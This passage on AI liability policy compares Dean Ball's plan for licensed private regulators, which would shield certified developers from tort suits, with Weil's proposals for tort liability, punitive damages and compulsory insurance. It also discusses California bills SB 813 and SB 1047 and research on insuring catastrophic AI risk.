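Dean Ball, the policy writer who urged safety advocates to consider a deal on preemption, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a government commission license several competing private regulators. A developer that chose one, met its safety standards and submitted to a yearly audit could not be sued in tort over harm done by people who misused its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

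Ball objects to tort law mainly because people will use AI for almost everything. A company that sells intelligence can foresee nearly any misuse of it, Ball argues, so people could sue AI developers over much of what goes wrong in the economy. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and Ball thinks AI developers should have similar protection. Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that innovative industries often have limited liability, and gives Covid vaccines and SpaceX launches as examples.

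The comparison with phones works well for a model that helps a criminal write emails, but less well for one that teaches someone to make a biological weapon, because the second model supplies a rare skill the person lacked. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are heavily regulated.

Ball also has practical objections. Lawyers sue whichever company has the most money, even if another is more to blame. Juries with no expertise in AI would set the first standards, in whatever order accidents occurred, and one bad ruling could delay American companies by months in their competition with China. He cites an estimate that 85 percent of the money from the public fund for vaccine injuries reaches victims, a much larger share than in tort suits.

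Weil's main defense of the proposal predates Ball's paper and replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrived. Several of its points also apply to Ball. Weil argues that regulators can make companies adopt known safety practices but cannot easily make them search for new ones, whereas a company that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to search. Weil also says no one yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems safe, so no set of standards could justify releasing developers from liability. Ball hopes that competing private regulators would discover better standards, but companies might also prefer the most lenient regulator. The commission could respond by revoking that regulator's license, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified.

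Ball and Weil disagree less about AI systems that escape their developers' control. Ball would leave companies liable if a model got out of its test environment and harmed outsiders, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI. He also suggests that the liability protection could weaken or end above a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. The rejected Illinois bill, by contrast, would have protected developers only from claims over the largest disasters.

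California considered a similar exchange in 2025 with SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill as giving civil immunity for harm caused by AI models that a private body had certified. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) reports that by May the bill offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

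### Insurers as regulators

The insurance requirement in Weil's proposal would bar a company from deploying a dangerous system unless an insurer agreed to cover the risk or the company had enough capital to cover it itself. This would put a price on the risk before anyone was hurt. It might also restrain a company whose leaders dismissed the danger, because they would have to persuade a more cautious outsider.

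Insurance can also make companies less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers reduced harm by auditing customers and paying for safety research, and others in which they set prices too low to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that injure people other than their customers. He recommends a narrow law requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer to cover only itself.

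Private insurers are still far from offering such coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI risk falls under ordinary policies that don't mention it and whose premiums don't account for it, and that insurers are starting to exclude it. Past losses are a poor guide to future ones because AI agents change so quickly. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one fault could lead thousands of customers to file claims at once.

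Trout and colleagues think that businesses using AI agents could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers worked together. Even $10 billion would pay for only 1 percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If such a catastrophe had a 0.2 percent chance of happening, the expected loss would be $2 billion, but an insurer that sold $10 billion of cover would expect to pay only $20 million, so its premium would reflect very little of the $2 billion. For the largest risks, such as a loss of control over AI, Trout and colleagues suggest combining a mutual insurer for developers with government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

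The punitive damages Weil proposes would give insurers more reason to care about catastrophic risk, because near misses would become expensive. But some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages. In those states, the proposal's punitive damages and insurance would not work together unless the law changed.

### What courts could do without a new statute

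Courts could adopt some of these ideas without waiting for a legislature.

| Change | Could a court adopt it alone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Letting juries infer carelessness from a malfunction | Yes | Judges may hesitate to extend an older rule to AI |
| Strict liability for dangerous AI systems | Yes, one state at a time | AI may be too common to count as abnormally dangerous |
| Punitive damages without malice or recklessness | In some states | The change would affect every kind of tort case |
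| Punitive damages for risks to strangers | Probably not | *Philip Morris v. Williams* |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Requires a statute |
| Ball's protection for certified developers | No | Requires a statute |

Courts made a comparable change when they adopted strict product liability. The American Law Institute, which helped spread that rule, now has a project on civil liability for AI. The project's reporter, the law professor Mark Geistfeld, seems unlikely to favor Weil's approach. He warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that one form of strict liability could raise insurance costs so much that it hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

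The punitive damages are much harder to obtain from a court. In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, a statute allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and requires unusually strong proof. Weil expects that legislation will probably be necessary. Legislation would also let companies know the rules in advance, whereas a court can announce a rule only when it decides a case. Weil points out that companies change their behavior because they expect to have to pay, and a few slow cases might not create that expectation in time.

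Advocates would therefore have to get the most ambitious parts of the proposal through a legislature, where companies can outspend them. A more modest California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after much of the industry objected.
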